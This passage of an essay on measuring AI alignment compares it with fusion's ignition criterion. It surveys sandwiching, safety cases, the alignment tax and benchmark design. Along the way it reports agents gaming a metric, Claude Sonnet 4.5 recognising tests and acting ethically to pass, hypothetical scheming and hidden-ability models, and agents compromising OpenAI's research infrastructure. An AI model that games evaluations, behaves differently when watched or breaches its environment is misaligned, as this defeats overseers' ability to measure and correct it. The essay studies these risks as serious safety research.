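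The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a more capable AI, and the experts supply the answers that humanity would lack. The long-term aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from experts, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. If a method succeeds often enough in this way, people might trust it where no expert could check it.

The first experiment left out the experts and scored the answers against existing answer keys. Paid participants, who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, answered exam questions and questions about a long story they had no time to read in full. They did about 10 percentage points better than the assistant alone and up to 36 points better than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with five people per task, and the researchers excluded one from each group who did better alone than the model did,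 because such a person does not fit the design.

Sandwiching could give researchers a scale for comparing oversight methods, with a natural endpoint where the experts find nothing to correct. But identifying that endpoint requires experts who are better than the model. As models improve, fewer tasks will have such experts, so researchers will have to extrapolate from the remaining ones.

### Research that machines can take over

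AI companies' plans make measures of alignment progress more urgent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company hopes such a system could also work on alignment, but writes that it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

Whether AI systems can take over a piece of research depends heavily on whether anyone can judge the results. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about alignment work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He regards much of the field as ordinary empirical science, which is harder to judge than a task with a score, but which people have judged well in the past. He worries more about conceptual research, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. He hopes that a large amount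 of automated empirical work would help people automate conceptual research safely.

Capability research is easier to automate than alignment research because benchmarks give quick feedback. Suppose AI systems can do 90% of capability research and 50% of alignment research, and do their share almost instantly. People still do the rest at the old speed, so capability research runs ten times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. Better measures of alignment would narrow that gap by letting AI systems do more of the alignment research.

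A score could let AI systems do a lot of work that only looks good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that this can happen even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. For example, one might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Once AI systems invent the measures as well as optimise them, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the research that relies on it.

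Agents nearly maxed out the "performance gap recovered" metric on small models without a detectable benefit on a production model, which is a mild case of the same problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored agents on several safety benchmarks at once. This makes gaming harder, but people still chose those benchmarks.

### When results from weaker models stop being a guide

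In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an influential argument against relying on such results. He argued that people cannot train a dangerous AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they have to train and test at a safe level, and the good behaviour has to carry over to a dangerous one. Some problems will not appear at the safe level. If AIs begin pretending to be aligned about midway through the sequence of problems, he reasoned, about half of the problems will appear only after that. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, as Marks does with planted faults, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones. They would also have to get the first critical attempt right, because a failure could leave nobody alive to try again.

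Fusion also involves extrapolation. ITER's fast helium nuclei may disturb its plasma in ways that no smaller machine could reveal. But if that happened, the partners would have a disappointing machine, and they would publish the results and design another.

Unlike a plasma, an AI model can also recognise when it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the rate was about 8%, which may be too low because some of the recognition remained. Anyone relying on the original score would have thought the problem was solved, but the researchers caught the error with a simple method derived from a single pair of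 contrasting prompts.

Alignment researchers disagree about how far to trust encouraging results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had shown worrying signs, such as cheating on tests. Another Anthropic researcher judges most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but does not consider the problem solved. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reports in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have so far been more aligned on several measures. He thinks the most important good news is the absence of significant scheming or collusion, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. He adds that if models did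 start scheming, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

These accounts of today's models are similar, and even Yudkowsky's argument allows for good scores at this stage. Evidence about whether a sharp change occurs at higher ability would help decide between the views. If each generation behaved as tests on the previous one had predicted, Yudkowsky's argument would be somewhat weaker, though he could reply that the dangerous level still lay ahead.

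### Safety cases as a threshold

The nearest thing to a threshold in AI safety is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in some industries, such as nuclear power, require safety cases. Bowkis and colleagues use the broader term "overall safety assessment". They say it should give a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A developer could then decide, for example, to release a model only if the estimated risk is below 1%.

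This compares a number with a limit, as Lawson's criterion does, but the 1% limit is a choice about how much risk is acceptable, whereas 4.3 keV follows from physics. A developer, a government and a bystander might choose different limits.

The estimate is also much less reliable than an energy balance, because it combines evidence that may all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that share an assumption about how models behave. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 50%. A model that is not scheming passes every paper's test, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about one time in 1,000, so ten passes lower the estimated risk to about 0.1%.

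Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that in that case a scheming model passes every test. A scheming model would pass all ten tests about 10% of the time, and the risk after ten passes would be about 9%, about 90 times higher. Ninety more papers with the same assumption would still leave the risk at about 9%. One test that did not depend on the assumption would lower it more. Engineers have methods for mapping such dependencies, but only the dependencies they know about.

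Developers would also have to repeat the assessment for every generation of models, and under some plans each model would help to assess the next. If each assessment had a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations would be nearly 10%. It is also hard to check whether the estimates are calibrated, because that would take many models with a risk estimate of about 1% and some way to find out later which of them had been scheming. Releasing the models to find out would risk the harm that the assessment is meant to prevent.

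A safety case can still be valuable as a list of reasons that outsiders can attack. A critic who finds the assumption shared by the ten papers can test it, while a bare score gives the critic less to test.

### The alignment tax

Engineering gain accounts for the electricity that a fusion plant uses to run itself. The nearest equivalent in alignment is the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned:

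alignment tax = (cost of the aligned system − cost of an equally capable unaligned one) / cost of the unaligned one

If a developer could build a model for $100 million and an aligned model of equal ability for $115 million, the alignment tax would be 15%. The tax also includes delays and lost performance. A low tax matters because developers under competitive pressure are more likely to accept it.

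Like gain, the tax depends on where people draw the boundary. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. On 7 August it moved work on one model, Astra, into more secure environments because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, so the restrictions reduced computing by 59% for that class but by about 2% across all the workloads OpenAI analysed. These were security measures, so they are only a stand-in for alignment work, but the alignment tax would have the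 same ambiguity.

The comparison with engineering gain fails in two ways. A plant with an engineering gain below zero has to buy electricity, but no particular alignment tax makes an aligned system unworkable, because what developers will pay depends on their rivals, their customers and the law. The more serious problem is that a meter can confirm that electricity left the plant, but no instrument can confirm that the spending made the system aligned, so a developer could get a tax of almost zero by using a cheap method that does not work.

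The alignment tax can also be negative. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, describes how work done in the name of alignment helped the three leading AI companies advance capabilities. If a method makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell, companies will adopt it on their own. They may then neglect methods that reduce risk but bring in no money.

Willingness to accept the alignment tax may matter more than its exact size. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. He estimates that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. This figure is a judgement, unlike an engineering gain, which is calculated from measured quantities.

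### A product that works without meeting the criterion

No one has to enforce fusion's threshold, because a plasma that falls far short of it cannot run a power plant. But a misaligned AI system can still do useful work for millions of customers, so its developer can earn money without meeting any alignment criterion. Someone therefore has to enforce the criterion, and must be able to defend the measure to people who would profit from ignoring it.

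A bad measure could also do more harm in AI alignment than in fusion. If the triple product had been a bad guide, fusion research would have wasted money and the world would have kept using other sources of energy, as it would if fusion arrived thirty years late. AI capabilities keep improving whether or not alignment research succeeds, so a bad measure of alignment could lead a company to release a dangerous system, and one that took too long to develop could arrive after the decision it was meant to inform.

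Alignment's target also moves, whereas a deuterium–tritium plasma needs the same temperature in 2026 as it did in 1955. Barak warns that alignment is improving too slowly to match the rising stakes. Suppose a model's rate of serious misbehaviour halves every year while people give it three times as many high-stakes tasks. The published rate would improve, but the number of incidents would rise by half each year.

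This is a reason to start on measures early, even though it also makes every measure less reliable. Barak does not want to wait for AI systems to solve the problem, because developers will be giving those systems higher-stakes work in the meantime. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, and researchers will need some way to tell whether each round helped.

### What a useful measure would need

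Alignment has neither a theoretical threshold nor a single common number, so researchers have to judge measures by more modest standards. One is whether a measure has a stated link to the outcome that matters. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for measurement theory that connects what a benchmark tests with the world outside it. People who propose a measure should therefore make a prediction that could fail. Marks could predict, for instance, that tools which raise an auditor's success rate on planted faults will also find more of the faults that users later report. If they did not, researchers would know that the score no longer reflected how well the tools work on real models.

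A measure also needs audits on cases the developer has not seen, preferably run by people who do not work for the developer. Marks admits that his team had only one test case, so it had to develop its auditing agents on the same case it used to evaluate them. Auditors would publish the score with an estimate of what it would be if the model did not suspect a test. For Sonnet 4.5, the two figures would have been 0% and about 8%.

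Researchers also need to separate the measure from general ability. Bowman and colleagues offer a definition that helps. They call a model capable of a task if it does well after modest extra training or a few good examples, and misaligned if it is capable but does badly when someone simply asks. The gap between those two results is a possible measure:

alignment gap = score after light training − score when simply asked

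A model that scores 85 after light training and 60 when simply asked has a gap of 25 points. If the next model scores 95 and 70, the gap is the same, so the improvement came from ability. This comparison works only for tasks where researchers have enough correct answers for the light training. It also misses a model that hides its ability in both tests.

Finally, the users of a measure need to decide in advance when they will reconsider it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and drug safety and concludes that researchers must keep refining their metrics. Wurzel and Hsu did this when they stopped using the triple product for laser shots beyond ignition, but they had years to notice the problem. Alignment researchers could tie the review to an event, such as the release of a more capable model or the first score near zero or 100%, and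 write down beforehand which results would make them drop the measure. Any measure that OpenAI intends to give an automated researcher as a goal should have such a review well before March 2028, while people can still follow the research well enough to see how a system is gaming the measure.
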